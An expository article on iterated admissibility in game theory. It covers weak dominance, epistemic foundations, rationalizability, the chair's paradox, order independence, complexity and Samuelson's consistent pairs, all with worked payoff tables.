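# Iterated admissibility in games: repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies and the assumption of rationality

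## Games, dominance and belief in rationality

Iterated admissibility is a procedure for solving games in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result depends on what the others do. An analyst removes every weakly dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, and repeats this with the remaining strategies until no more can be removed. The procedure yields sharp predictions in many games that economists study, including auctions and voting. It is hard to say what players would have to believe about one another to choose the strategies that survive. Epistemic game theory, a field since the 1980s, addresses such problems by deriving predictions about play from explicit assumptions about the players' rationality and beliefs.

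They began with an easier case, the repeated removal of strictly dominated strategies, and most of the vocabulary comes from there.

### A small game

A finite two-player game in matrix form consists of a finite list of strategies for each player and a table of payoffs. Ann chooses a row and Bob chooses a column, without seeing each other's choice. Each cell lists Ann's payoff first and Bob's second. Both players know the whole table.

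| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **U** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **D** | 2, 0 | 2, 1 |

Ann cannot know which column Bob will pick, so she needs a belief, which assigns a probability to each of his strategies. Let p be the probability she gives to L and 1 − p the probability she gives to R. A row's expected payoff is the average of its two payoffs, weighted by these probabilities. This is 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, for T, 4p for U, 4 − 3p for M, and 2 for D for every p. A strategy is a best reply to a belief if none of the player's other strategies has a higher expected payoff under that belief. So T is a best reply when p is at least one half, and M is a best reply when p is at most one half.

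A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own strategies, such as a fair coin toss between T and M. *Epistemic Game Theory* (Dekel and Siniscalchi, 2015) takes the view that players never randomise. The analysis below does not require them to, because it uses mixed strategies only as a standard of comparison.

Ann's expected payoff is π(s, t) when she plays s, which may be pure or mixed, and Bob plays t. A mixed strategy σ, which may put all its probability on one pure strategy, strictly dominates s if π(σ, t) > π(s, t) for every t. It weakly dominates s if π(σ, t) ≥ π(s, t) for every t, with strict inequality for at least one t. A strategy is admissible if no mixed strategy weakly dominates it.

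In the table, a coin toss between T and M strictly dominates D, since it yields 2.5 against either column and D yields 2. No single row dominates D, because T yields less than D against R, and M yields less than D against L. T weakly dominates U, since both yield 4 against L and T yields 1 more against R. Nothing strictly dominates U, because 4 is the most Ann can get against L.

### Dominance and best replies

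Dominance compares payoffs without using probabilities about Bob, while a best reply depends on what Ann believes. Two equivalences connect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) sets out the first as a lemma, which states that a strategy is strictly dominated exactly when it is not a best reply to any belief. One direction follows by averaging. If the coin toss between T and M beats D in every column, it beats D under any weighting of the columns, so T or M must also beat D under that weighting. Here the larger of 1 + 3p and 4 − 3p is always at least 2.5, so D, with a payoff of 2, is never a best reply.

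The other direction, that a strategy is a best reply to some belief if no mixture beats it in every column, can be shown geometrically. Represent each row by a point whose horizontal coordinate is its payoff against L and whose vertical coordinate is its payoff against R. T is then (4, 1), U is (4, 0), M is (1, 4) and D is (2, 2), and the mixed strategies fill the region these points span. A belief fixes the slope of a family of parallel lines, each joining points of equal expected payoff, and Ann's best replies are the points of the region on the outermost line that touches it. If no mixture beats a strategy in every column, some such line passes through its point with the whole region on or behind the line, and the line's slope gives the belief. D lies behind the edge from T to M, so it is not a best reply to any belief.

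Ann can justify U only if she is certain that Bob will play L. U lies directly below T, and the only outermost line through it is vertical, which corresponds to p = 1. In payoffs, U gives 4p and T gives 1 + 3p, which are equal when p = 1, but T gives more for any smaller p. This illustrates a lemma in *Admissibility in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) that a strategy is admissible exactly when it is a best reply to some full-support belief, here a belief that gives every strategy of the opponent a positive probability. T is a best reply when p = 0.9, for example, and M when p = 0.1, so both are admissible. U is inadmissible because T is better under every full-support belief.

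### Types

So far, Ann may believe anything about Bob. If she also thinks he is rational, she can no longer hold some of these beliefs, and identifying which ones requires describing her beliefs about his beliefs. The first level is what Ann believes about Bob's strategy, the second is what she believes about his strategy together with his belief about hers, and so on without end. In 1967–68, John Harsanyi found a compact way to represent such a hierarchy. Each player has a set of types, and each type stands for one probability distribution over the opponent's possible (strategy, type) pairs. The list of types with their distributions is a type structure. Here is one for the game above, with two types for each player.

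| Type | Belief about the other player |
|---|---|
| Ann's a₁ | (L, b₁) with probability 1 |
| Ann's a₂ | (L, b₁) with probability 1/4, (R, b₂) with probability 3/4 |
| Bob's b₁ | (T, a₁) with probability 1 |
| Bob's b₂ | (D, a₁) with probability 1 |

If Ann's type is a₂, she thinks Bob is three times as likely to play R as L. She also thinks that if he plays R, he is certain she will play D, and that if he plays L, he is certain she will play T. Following the labels another step gives her beliefs about his beliefs about her beliefs, and so the four lines contain every layer of the players' beliefs.

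The distributions have to cover strategies and types jointly. Dekel and Siniscalchi show why with a game in which two players each choose H or T and want to match. Suppose one player thinks the other is equally likely to choose H or T, and also equally likely to expect H or T. We can't tell whether this player believes the other is rational without knowing which choice goes with which expectation. The other player may choose H when expecting H, which is rational, or H when expecting T, which is not.

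A strategy and a type form a rational pair if the strategy is a best reply to the type's belief about the opponent's strategy. The type alone does not determine whether a player is rational, because a player of any type can choose any strategy. In the example, Ann's rational pairs are (T, a₁), (U, a₁) and (M, a₂), and Bob's are (L, b₁) and (R, b₂).

### Common belief in rationality

In this literature, a player believes something if they assign it probability 1. Rationality and common belief in rationality holds when both players are rational, each believes that the other is rational, each believes that the other believes this, and so on through every level. Common belief in rationality alone would constrain only what the players think, so they could still act irrationally.

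In the example, these conditions eliminate pairs one after another. If Bob's type is b₂, he expects Ann to play D, which is not rational for her under any belief. He therefore does not believe that she is rational, and (R, b₂) is eliminated. If Ann's type is a₂, she believes that Bob is rational, because both pairs she considers possible are rational. But she gives probability 3/4 to (R, b₂), so she does not believe that Bob believes in her rationality, and (M, a₂) is eliminated at the next level. The pairs (T, a₁), (U, a₁) and (L, b₁) satisfy all further conditions.

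Removing strictly dominated strategies from the table, ignoring the types, gives the same order of elimination. D is strictly dominated from the start, so it is removed first. In every remaining row, L gives Bob a payoff of 1 and R gives him 0, so R is removed next. Once only L is left for Bob, M gives Ann 1 and T gives her 4, so M is removed too. T and U remain for Ann, and L for Bob.

This holds in general. A rational player chooses a best reply to some belief, and so, by the equivalence for strict dominance, never plays a strictly dominated strategy. A player who believes that the opponent is rational gives probability 0 to the opponent's strictly dominated strategies. What this player can rationally choose is therefore a best reply to a belief over the smaller set, which means a strategy that is not strictly dominated once the opponent's losing options are gone. Each further level of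 belief adds one more round of removal. No strategy has to be readmitted on the way, because one that is strictly dominated against all of the opponent's strategies is also strictly dominated against any selection of them. (Weak dominance lacks this property: with R gone, T and U tie.)

Conversely, every strategy that survives all the rounds is a best reply to some belief about the opponent's surviving strategies. An analyst can give each surviving strategy a type that holds such a belief and that pairs the opponent's surviving strategies with types that justify them in the same way. In the resulting structure, rationality and common belief in rationality allow exactly the strategies that survive. Dekel and Siniscalchi credit the theorem to Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel in 1987 and to Tommy Tan and Sérgio da Costa Werlang in 1988. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,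 it has been called the fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory.

### Rationalizability

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, had independently reached the substance of this result a few years earlier, without type structures. Their papers appeared in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Both economists wanted to know what rationality alone implies in a game. The usual answer was Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. They thought rationality alone did not imply this much, because players who choose without seeing one another's choices can only optimise against what they expect, and their expectations may be wrong.

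Bernheim assumed that players assign probabilities to their opponents' choices, and that it is common knowledge that all of them maximise expected payoff given those probabilities. A strategy is rationalizable if an unending chain of conjectures consistent with these premises can support it. In matching pennies, Ann wins if two coins show the same face and Bob wins if they differ. Ann may play heads because she expects heads from Bob. She can explain his heads by supposing that he expects tails from her, her tails by supposing that she expects tails from him, and his tails by supposing that he expects heads from her. The chain is then back at Ann's heads and can repeat forever, so all four strategies are rationalizable, even though in every outcome one of the players would rather have chosen differently.

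Bernheim proved that rationalizable strategies exist in every game with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, including all finite games. He also proved that they are exactly the strategies that remain after repeatedly discarding those that are not best replies to any belief about the opponents' remaining strategies. With two players, this is equivalent to repeatedly removing strictly dominated strategies.

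Rationalizability and repeated strict dominance can give different results only in games with three or more players, because Bernheim required each player to regard the opponents' choices as statistically independent. He reasoned that people who choose separately cannot affect one another. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, taken from Brandenburger and Friedenberg, has a third player, Charles, who faces Ann's choice of u or d and Bob's choice of l or r. Strategy x gives Charles 3 if Ann plays u, and z gives him 3 if she plays d. Strategy y gives him 2 at (u, l) and at (d, r). All other payoffs to him are zero. If Charles gives probability one half to each of those two combinations, his expected payoff is 2 from y and 1.5 from x or z, so y is not strictly dominated. If he instead treats the choices as independent and gives u probability α, his expected payoff from y is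 at most twice the larger of α and 1 − α, while the better of x and z gives him three times that amount, so y is never a best reply. Later definitions mostly allow correlated beliefs, since Charles may be uncertain about something that affects both opponents, and under these definitions rationalizability and repeated strict dominance coincide for any number of players.

Pearce also introduced a related notion, the best-response set. It consists of a set of strategies for Ann and a set for Bob, such that each strategy in either set is a best reply to some belief concentrated on the other set. In the four-row game, {T} with {L}, {U} with {L}, and {T, U} with {L} are all best-response sets. The largest best-response set always consists of the rationalizable strategies.

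The smaller sets matter because a type structure can omit some beliefs. Suppose Ann and Bob both receive 1 at (u, l) and at (d, r), and 0 otherwise. All their strategies are rationalizable. But in a type structure with one type each, where Ann is certain of l and Bob is certain of u, rationality and common belief in rationality allow only (u, l). Such a structure can describe players whose shared history, such as a convention, rules out other expectations. Dekel and Siniscalchi state the general result that, in any type structure, the strategies compatible with rationality and common belief in rationality form a "full" best-response set, meaning that each strategy in it has a supporting belief whose other best replies also belong to the set. Every full best-response set arises from some type structure. In a complete type structure, which has a type for every possible belief, the set consists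 of all rationalizable strategies.

### Strategies that only certainty can justify

U survives to the end of the four-row game, although T is never worse for Ann and might be better. Bernheim found it troubling that weakly dominated strategies could be rationalizable, and he gave an extreme example from Mark Machina. Two players each name a positive integer. The lower number wins 1 from the higher, and equal numbers pay nothing. The only sensible choice is 1, yet every positive integer is rationalizable, because 50 is a best reply to 51, which is a best reply to 52, and so on without end. Bernheim did not think such choices strictly irrational, since a player who is completely certain that the opponent will avoid some strategy loses nothing by ignoring it, but he doubted that anyone is ever that certain.

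Pearce proposed a stronger form of rationalizability for players known to be cautious as well as rational. Brandenburger and colleagues later took a rational player to be one who chooses a best reply and rules nothing out. They asked which strategies Ann and Bob can play if each thinks the other is rational in this sense, thinks that the other thinks so, and so on. The argument from common belief in rationality does not settle this question.

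## Iterated admissibility: the procedure and its origins

In Brandenburger and colleagues' definition of iterated admissibility, each round removes both players' weakly dominated strategies simultaneously. Let A₀ contain all of Ann's strategies and B₀ all of Bob's, and let Aₘ and Bₘ be what remains after m rounds. Then Aₘ₊₁ consists of the strategies in Aₘ that no mixture of strategies in Aₘ weakly dominates when Bob can only choose from Bₘ. The rule for Bₘ₊₁ is the same with the players exchanged. The strategies in Aₘ and Bₘ are called m-admissible, and a strategy that is m-admissible for every m is iteratively admissible.

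In a finite game the procedure must stop, because every round removes at least one strategy until a round removes nothing, and after that the game no longer changes. The procedure also always leaves each player at least one strategy. For any belief of Ann's that gives positive probability to exactly the strategies in Bₘ, some strategy in Aₘ has the highest expected payoff. A mixture that weakly dominated this strategy would have a higher expected payoff, so no such mixture exists and the strategy survives the round.

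In the game with rows T, U, M and D, the first round removes U along with D. The next two rounds remove R and then M, as repeated strict dominance did. This leaves only T and L, whereas strict dominance also kept U.

The difference can be much larger. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Rationalizability and Iterated Elimination of Dominated Actions*, set an exercise in which Ann and Bob each announce a whole number from 0 to 100. If the numbers add up to 100 or less, each player receives their own number. If they add up to more, the player with the lower number receives that number and the other receives the rest of the 100, or each receives 50 if the numbers are equal. Announcing 50 guarantees 50, so every number below 50 is strictly dominated. Strict dominance eliminates no other numbers, because every number from 50 to 100 yields 50 when the other player announces 50.

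In its first round, iterated admissibility removes every number up to 50. The number 51 weakly dominates 50 because it never yields less than 50 and often yields 51. Any two of the remaining numbers add up to more than 100, so 99 now weakly dominates 100. It does equally well against lower numbers and better against 99 and 100. Once 100 is removed, 98 weakly dominates 99 for the same reason, and the removals continue one number at a time down to 52. After fifty rounds only 51 is left, and each player receives 50.

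### The chair's paradox

The best-known application is to voting. A committee of three, including a chair, chooses among candidates a, b and c. Each member votes for one candidate, and a candidate with two or more votes wins. If all three members vote differently, the candidate the chair voted for wins. The chair ranks the candidates a, b, c from best to worst, the second member ranks them b, c, a, and the third ranks them c, a, b. If everyone votes for their favourite, the vote is tied and a wins.

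The chair's vote decides the result when the other two members disagree and has no effect when they agree. Voting for *a* therefore weakly dominates the chair's other votes.

When the chair and the third member disagree, the second member can elect the candidate the third member votes for by voting the same way. Any other vote elects the chair's choice. The second member's vote therefore changes the result only by electing the candidate it is cast for. Since a is the second member's worst candidate and b the favourite, voting for b weakly dominates voting for a. Voting for c survives because it is the best choice when the chair votes for a and the third member votes for c. By the same reasoning, the third member discards b and keeps c and a.

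After this first round the chair's vote is fixed at a, and the winner depends on the other two as follows.

| | Third member votes c | Third member votes a |
|---|---|---|
| **Second member votes b** | a | a |
| **Second member votes c** | c | a |

The other two members both prefer c to a. For each of them, voting for c sometimes elects c and otherwise makes no difference, so it weakly dominates their other remaining vote. After the second round of removal, both vote for c, and the chair's worst candidate wins. Because the chair can break ties, voting for a is safe for the chair whatever the others do. The others can therefore predict the chair's vote, and the second member, who likes a least, votes for c with the third member instead of for b.

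The chair's loss extends beyond these rankings. According to *The Chairman's Paradox Revisited* (2007), having a tie-breaking vote lowers the chair's prior probability of getting what the chair wants under plurality voting on three alternatives.

But the prediction depends on the second round. In *The Trembling Chairman Paradox*, Alós-Ferrer (2022) regards iterated admissibility as controversial and applies trembling-hand perfection instead. This condition requires each strategy in an equilibrium to remain a best reply when the other players make very rare mistakes. Two combinations of votes meet it. One is the outcome above. In the other, the chair and the third member vote for a and the second member votes for b, so the chair's favourite wins. The third member cannot improve on this, because a vote for c would produce a tie, which still elects a. Each member's vote is admissible in the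 original game, so one round of removal does not exclude this outcome.

### The order of removal

The result of removing weakly dominated strategies, unlike strictly dominated ones, can depend on whether an analyst removes them one at a time or together, as this game from Osborne and Rubinstein illustrates.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

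M weakly dominates both T and B. If the analyst removes only T, R gives Bob 1 against both M and B, while L gives him 1 against M and 0 against B, so L is removed next. Ann then receives 2 and Bob 1 in either remaining row. If the analyst first removes only B, L gives Bob 1 against both T and M, while R gives him 0 against T and 1 against M. R is then removed, and each player receives 1. If the analyst removes T and B together, Bob is indifferent between L and R, so the procedure stops and both outcomes remain possible.

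Apt (2004), in *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*, attributes such results to a lack of heredity. A dominance relation is hereditary if, whenever it holds between two strategies, it still holds in every smaller game that contains both. Strict dominance has this property, but weak dominance can disappear when other strategies are removed, as it did between T and U in the four-row game. In the present game, after T is removed, R weakly dominates L only because it does better against B, so removing B as well leaves L and R tied.

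Apt's proofs use Newman's lemma, a 1942 result about step-by-step reductions that cannot go on forever. If any two steps from the same position can always be continued until they reach a common position, then every sequence of steps from a given starting point has the same end. The example violates this condition. After removing T, the analyst can remove either L or B. Removing L leaves M and B tied, and removing B leaves L and R tied. Neither game allows another removal, so the two paths never meet.

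The usual remedy is the rule in the recursion, which removes every weakly dominated strategy of every player at once. Bicchieri and Schulte (1996), in *Common Reasoning About Admissibility*, attribute this convention to Rochet (1980), Moulin (1986) and Harper (1991). They defend it because it captures how players would reason if all of them applied admissibility and knew that the others did. A player who reasons this way has no reason to notice that T is inadmissible but overlook that B is too. The rule also leaves a unique set of surviving strategies in every game.

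That answer is not always the sharpest one available. The lecture notes *Weak Dominance and Never Best Responses* contain the following game.

| | L | R | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

L weakly dominates M and R. If both are removed at once, Ann receives 0 from either row and the procedure stops. Bob then receives 1 or 0 depending on Ann's choice, and she is indifferent between the rows. If only R is removed, T weakly dominates B because it is better against M. Removing B and M then leaves the single outcome (T, L). The slower procedure eliminates more because M, which Bob has no reason to play, is still present when T is compared with B.

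Removing weakly dominated strategies can also eliminate equilibria. In an example from the same notes, matching pennies has a third strategy, "edge", and both players get −1 whenever either of them uses it. Both players choosing edge is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can improve by changing alone, and it is the only one in pure strategies. But edge is weakly dominated for both players, and removing it leaves ordinary matching pennies, which has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Removal cannot add equilibria in a finite game, because every equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original.

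### When order does not matter

Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, identified a large class of games in which the order of removal has no effect on payoffs. These games satisfy a condition called transference of decisionmaker indifference, which requires that if a player gets the same payoff from two of their own strategies, given the other players' strategies, then switching between the two doesn't change anyone else's payoff either. In symbols, if r and t are two strategies of player i and s is the others' strategies, πᵢ(r, s) = πᵢ(t, s) must imply πⱼ(r, s) = πⱼ(t, s) for every player j.

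The game with T, M and B violates this condition in one place. When Ann plays M, Bob receives 1 from either column, but Ann receives 1 if he chooses L and 2 if he chooses R. The order of removal determines how Bob breaks this tie, and so affects Ann's payoff. If the condition holds, strategies that become tied for their owner are also tied for everyone else, so it makes no difference which of them remains. Any two orders then end in the same game, apart from duplicate strategies and names, provided that each continues until no weakly dominated strategies remain.

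Many games of interest satisfy the condition. In the committee vote, no member is indifferent between two candidates, so if a member is indifferent between two votes, both must lead to the same winner, and the other members are indifferent too. The prediction that c wins therefore holds for every order of removal. Zero-sum games also satisfy it, because one player's payoff determines the other's. An earlier working-paper version, *Order Independence for Iterated Weak Dominance*, adds the matrix form of any generic game tree, roughly one without coincidental ties between payoffs.

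For other games, Marx and Swinkels defined a narrower relation, nice weak dominance. One strategy nicely weakly dominates another if it weakly dominates it and, whenever the player choosing between them is indifferent, so are all the other players. Up to duplicate strategies and names, repeated removal under this relation gives the same result in any order, and that result includes everything that any order of removal under ordinary weak dominance can leave. In the game with T, M and B, M nicely weakly dominates both T and B, but neither of Bob's columns ever nicely weakly dominates the other. M therefore remains with L and R, which preserves both of the payoff pairs that different orders of ordinary removal produce.

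Earlier work on voting had come close to this. Østerdal (2003), in *Iterated weak dominance and subgame dominance*, describes a 1983 result by Gretlein for games in which players have strict preferences over outcomes. Gretlein proved that removing only some dominated strategies in each round never eliminates an outcome that would survive if all of them were removed in each round. Østerdal extended this to all games with the transference property. In these games, after k rounds of partial removal, at most k further rounds are enough to reach a game equivalent to the one produced by k rounds of full removal. This implies order independence for pure strategies.

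Østerdal also gives a short proof of a theorem by Christian Ewerhart about two-player games of pure conflict in which the players move in turn and see every move. If such a game has at most n possible outcomes, n − 1 rounds of iterated admissibility determine the result. Chess can end in a win, a draw or a loss, so two rounds would be enough, but chess has far too many strategies for anyone to carry out those rounds.

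### Computing the result

The choice of rule also affects how hard the procedure is to compute. Pauly (2009), in *The Complexity of Iterated Strategy Elimination*, studied how hard it is to decide whether a given strategy can be eliminated, considering only dominance by pure strategies. If all dominated strategies are removed at once in each round, the problem is computationally easy, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game. A computer can find the dominated strategies in each round by comparing strategies in pairs, and there can be no more rounds than strategies.

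If the analyst may choose the order, the problem is to decide whether some sequence of removals eliminates the strategy. A computer can quickly check a proposed sequence, but finding one can be hard because an early removal can block a later one, as removing B did for L. The problem is NP-complete even if the payoffs take only two values, so computer scientists expect no method to be fast in every case.

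In zero-sum games, the problem with a free choice of order becomes easy again. Marx and Swinkels's theorem suggests this, since a computer need not search through the sequences if they all lead to equivalent games. Pauly proved that even the all-at-once procedure, in which each round depends on the result of the one before, is P-complete, again with only two payoff values. It is therefore among the problems least likely to run much faster on parallel processors.

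### History

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed the procedure in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*. Its first major use was in the theory of voting. Robin Farquharson's *Theory of Voting* (1969), a revision of his 1958 doctoral thesis on voting procedures, introduced the chair's paradox. Farquharson wanted to predict what "sophisticated" voters would do, meaning voters who take account of how others are likely to vote. Political scientists later complained that his method was laborious for plurality votes and often failed to single out a result.

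In *Dominance Solvable Voting Schemes* (1979), Hervé Moulin studied the games in which the method does settle the result. A game is dominance solvable if every player is indifferent between all the outcomes that survive iterated admissibility. The committee vote and the game of announcing numbers are dominance solvable, but the game with T, M and B is not, because Ann still cares which column Bob chooses.

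Bernheim and Pearce both considered refinements for cautious players in 1984, but the main procedure in their papers, rationalizability, corresponds to removing strictly dominated strategies. Brandenburger and colleagues therefore credit them with the answer for strict dominance.

Admissibility had an older justification in decision theory. Bicchieri and Schulte derive it from two principles. The first is Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which roughly requires someone who would prefer an option whether or not an event occurs to prefer it before finding out. The second is strict coherence, which Abner Shimony discussed in 1955 and which forbids giving probability zero to anything that might happen. The derivation needs strict coherence because certainty about the opponent's choice can justify a weakly dominated strategy, as it does for U.

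Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens brought admissibility into the debate about which Nash equilibria are reasonable. Their paper *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986) discusses its long history and treats it as a requirement of a good theory of equilibrium. Dominated strategies caused problems for some existing theories, including proper equilibrium, a refinement in which players are much less likely to make more harmful mistakes than less harmful ones. Deleting a dominated strategy from a game can change which equilibria are proper, even though nobody should want to play that strategy.

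Samuelson (1991) recounts in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge* that Kohlberg and Mertens considered an obvious response, which was to apply iterated admissibility first and then look for equilibria in what remained. They rejected it because replacing a cell of the payoff table with a small constant-sum game, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, can change which strategies are dominated. The players should regard the two versions as equivalent if the small game's value equals the payoffs in the cell.

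Samuelson started from a more basic problem, which was how the procedure relates to what the players know about one another. Luce and Raiffa, and later Moulin in 1986, had described the procedure without discussing this. By the late 1980s some economists assumed that iterated admissibility followed if everyone avoided weakly dominated strategies and this was common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew it, everyone knew that everyone knew it, and so on. One reason for doubt was that the result could change with the order in which an analyst removed strategies, which would be odd if the players' knowledge fully determined which strategies they should reject.

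Samuelson pointed to two further puzzles, both of which arise in the four-row game. Ann rejects U in the first round only because T is better against R. In the second round Bob's R is eliminated, and against L alone U is as good as T. U stays eliminated even though Ann's reason for rejecting it has disappeared. The procedure also seems to require her to change her mind about Bob. To reject U in the first round, she must treat both of his strategies as possible, but to reject M later, she must be sure that he will not play R.

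## Why admissibility cannot simply be common knowledge

Samuelson modeled the players' knowledge explicitly to find out what common knowledge of admissibility implies. He found that the result often differs from iterated admissibility, and that in some games admissibility cannot be common knowledge.

The model consists of a set of possible worlds. In each world, Ann and Bob each have a choice set, which contains the strategies that player might choose there. Each player also regards certain worlds as possible, always including the actual world, because nobody can know something false. Players know their own choice sets, so Ann's is the same in every world she regards as possible, while Bob's may vary.

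Let Y contain every strategy that Bob might choose in at least one of the worlds Ann regards as possible. Let α(Y) be the set of all her strategies that nothing weakly dominates when Bob can only choose from Y. Ann applies admissibility if her choice set is exactly α(Y). For Bob, X and β(X) are defined in the same way, with the players exchanged. Admissibility is common knowledge in a world if it is common knowledge there that both players apply it. (Samuelson's choice sets also include mixed strategies, but listing the pure ones is enough for the games below.)

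When the players know each other's choice sets, the conditions reduce to X = α(Y) and Y = β(X), where X is Ann's choice set and Y is Bob's. Samuelson calls such an (X, Y) a consistent pair. If a game has one, a model with a single world and these two choice sets makes admissibility common knowledge. Players who are unsure of each other's choice sets can sometimes have common knowledge of admissibility in other ways.

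In the game with rows T, U, M and D, ({T, U}, {L}) is a consistent pair. If Bob's choice set is {L}, T and U each give Ann 4 and her other rows give her less, so α({L}) = {T, U}. Against either of these rows, L gives Bob 1 and R gives him 0, so β({T, U}) = {L}. Ann's set in this pair includes U, which iterated admissibility removes in the first round. U can remain in her set because α is always computed by comparing all of Ann's original strategies, whereas a strategy removed under iterated admissibility stays removed.

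### A game with no consistent pair

The following game has the structure of Samuelson's best-known example.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Suppose Ann thinks Bob might play either column. T then weakly dominates B, so her choice set is {T}. Bob knows this, and his only good reply is L. But Ann knows this too, and against L alone T and B both give her 1, so B also belongs in her choice set. Bob must now allow for B, against which R is better than L. Neither column dominates the other, so his choice set becomes {L, R}, as Ann first assumed, and the reasoning repeats.

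The problem remains even if the players are unsure of each other's choice sets. If Ann's choice set contained B in some world, she would have to know there that Bob would not play R, so his choice set in that world would be {L}. But Bob always regards the world he is in as possible, so he would have to allow for both T and B, and his choice set would be {L, R}. Ann's choice set must therefore be {T} in every world, which makes Bob's {L} in every world. Ann's choice set must then contain B, which contradicts its being {T}. So no model of this game makes admissibility common knowledge.

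Iterated admissibility handles the same game easily. It removes B and then R, which leaves (T, L).

Strict dominance cannot produce such a cycle, because a strictly dominated strategy stays dominated when fewer of the opponent's strategies are possible. A weakly dominated strategy may stop being dominated. Here α({L, R}) is {T}, but α({L}) is {T, B}.

### Games with several consistent pairs

In other games, common knowledge of admissibility is possible but does not determine what the players may choose.

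| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

T weakly dominates B, and L weakly dominates R. If Ann knows that Bob will play L, she has no reason to avoid B. Bob must then allow for B, which gives him a reason to avoid R, so ({T, B}, {L}) is a consistent pair. The same argument with the players exchanged shows that ({T}, {L, R}) is also consistent. The natural prediction, ({T}, {L}), is inconsistent because B is as good as T for Ann when she is sure that Bob will play L.

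Samuelson considered several rules for choosing among consistent pairs. One keeps only the strategies that belong to every pair, which would give T and L here. This rule fails in a coordination game where both players receive 1 at (T, L) and (B, R) and nothing otherwise, because ({T}, {L}) and ({B}, {R}) are both consistent but share no strategy. More generally, Samuelson proved that every strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing strategy alone, forms a consistent pair.

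Taking the largest consistent pair works in the coordination game, where the players' full strategy sets form a consistent pair. It doesn't work in the game above, because neither consistent pair contains the other. Combining the two pairs would readmit both B and R, so each player's choice set would contain a weakly dominated strategy.

The coordination game also shows that iterated admissibility does not always eliminate more strategies than common knowledge of admissibility does. No strategy is dominated, so iterated admissibility keeps all four, whereas the pair ({T}, {L}) excludes B and R.

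In the game with two consistent pairs, players can have the choice sets {T} and {L} if they do not know that these are their choice sets. Samuelson models this with three worlds.

| World | Ann's choice set | Bob's choice set | Worlds Ann regards as possible | Worlds Bob regards as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {T} | {L} | 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | {T, B} | {L} | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | {T} | {L, R} | 1 and 3 | 3 |

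In world 1, Ann thinks Bob's choice set may be {L, R}, so she avoids B. Bob thinks hers may be {T, B}, so he avoids R. Both players also apply admissibility in the other two worlds, so admissibility is common knowledge in all three. But if either player learned the other's choice set in world 1, that player's dominated strategy would become acceptable again. In another of Samuelson's games, each player has a dominant strategy, but even this kind of uncertainty cannot restrict both players to their dominant strategies.

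### A different prediction

Even a unique consistent pair can disagree with iterated admissibility, as in this game.

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 5 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **M** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **B** | 0, −1 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

Iterated admissibility first removes M, because T is as good as M against L and better against C and R. C is then better for Bob than R against every remaining row, so R is removed next. T now weakly dominates B, so B is removed. Once only T is left, Bob prefers L to C, so the prediction is (T, L).

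If Bob plays only L, however, M gives Ann 3, the same as T, so her choice set is {T, M}. Against these two rows, L is always better than C and weakly dominates R, so Bob's choice set is {L}. The only consistent pair is ({T, M}, {L}). Ann receives 3 from either row, but Bob receives 5 if she plays T and 1 if she plays M.

### Two separate difficulties

One difficulty, often called the inclusion–exclusion problem, is that caution and belief in an opponent's rationality can require a player to hold contradictory beliefs at the same moment. In the game with no consistent pair, caution requires Ann to include R among the strategies Bob might play, but if she believes that he is rational and expects her to play T, she has to exclude it.

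Samuelson did not find this conflict surprising, since common knowledge can require a certainty even stronger than probability 1. He left open which of the two ideas theorists should give up, but suggested common knowledge was the better candidate. Brandenburger and colleagues later changed the description of belief, letting Ann regard R as infinitely less likely than L but still possible. Ewerhart (1998), in *Rationality and the definition of consistent pairs*, had already used such beliefs to redefine consistent pairs so that every game has one.

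The other difficulty, which U illustrated, is that the reason for removing a strategy can later disappear. *Admissibility and Common Knowledge* (Asheim and Dufwenberg, 1996) contains a game in which this problem remains after the inclusion–exclusion problem has gone.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **M** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

T weakly dominates B. Once B is removed, L weakly dominates R because it is better against M. Once R is removed, T is better than M, so only (T, L) is left. Now suppose Bob is almost certain that Ann will play T but, being cautious, does not quite rule out M or B. Both columns give him 1 against T, so he should choose L if he thinks M is more likely than B, and R if he thinks B is more likely than M.

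Iterated admissibility selects L because M is still in the game after B is removed. Asheim and Dufwenberg object that the procedure also removes M, one step after R. If M and B are both unreasonable in the end, it is unclear why Bob should consider B less likely than M merely because the procedure removed it earlier.

### Does a choice set need every undominated strategy?

Samuelson's contradiction depends on the requirement that a choice set contain every undominated strategy. If a choice set could be any selection of undominated strategies, {T} and {L} would be acceptable in the game with no consistent pair, because T is undominated against L and L is undominated against T. Ann would not play B, even though it would be as good as T against L.

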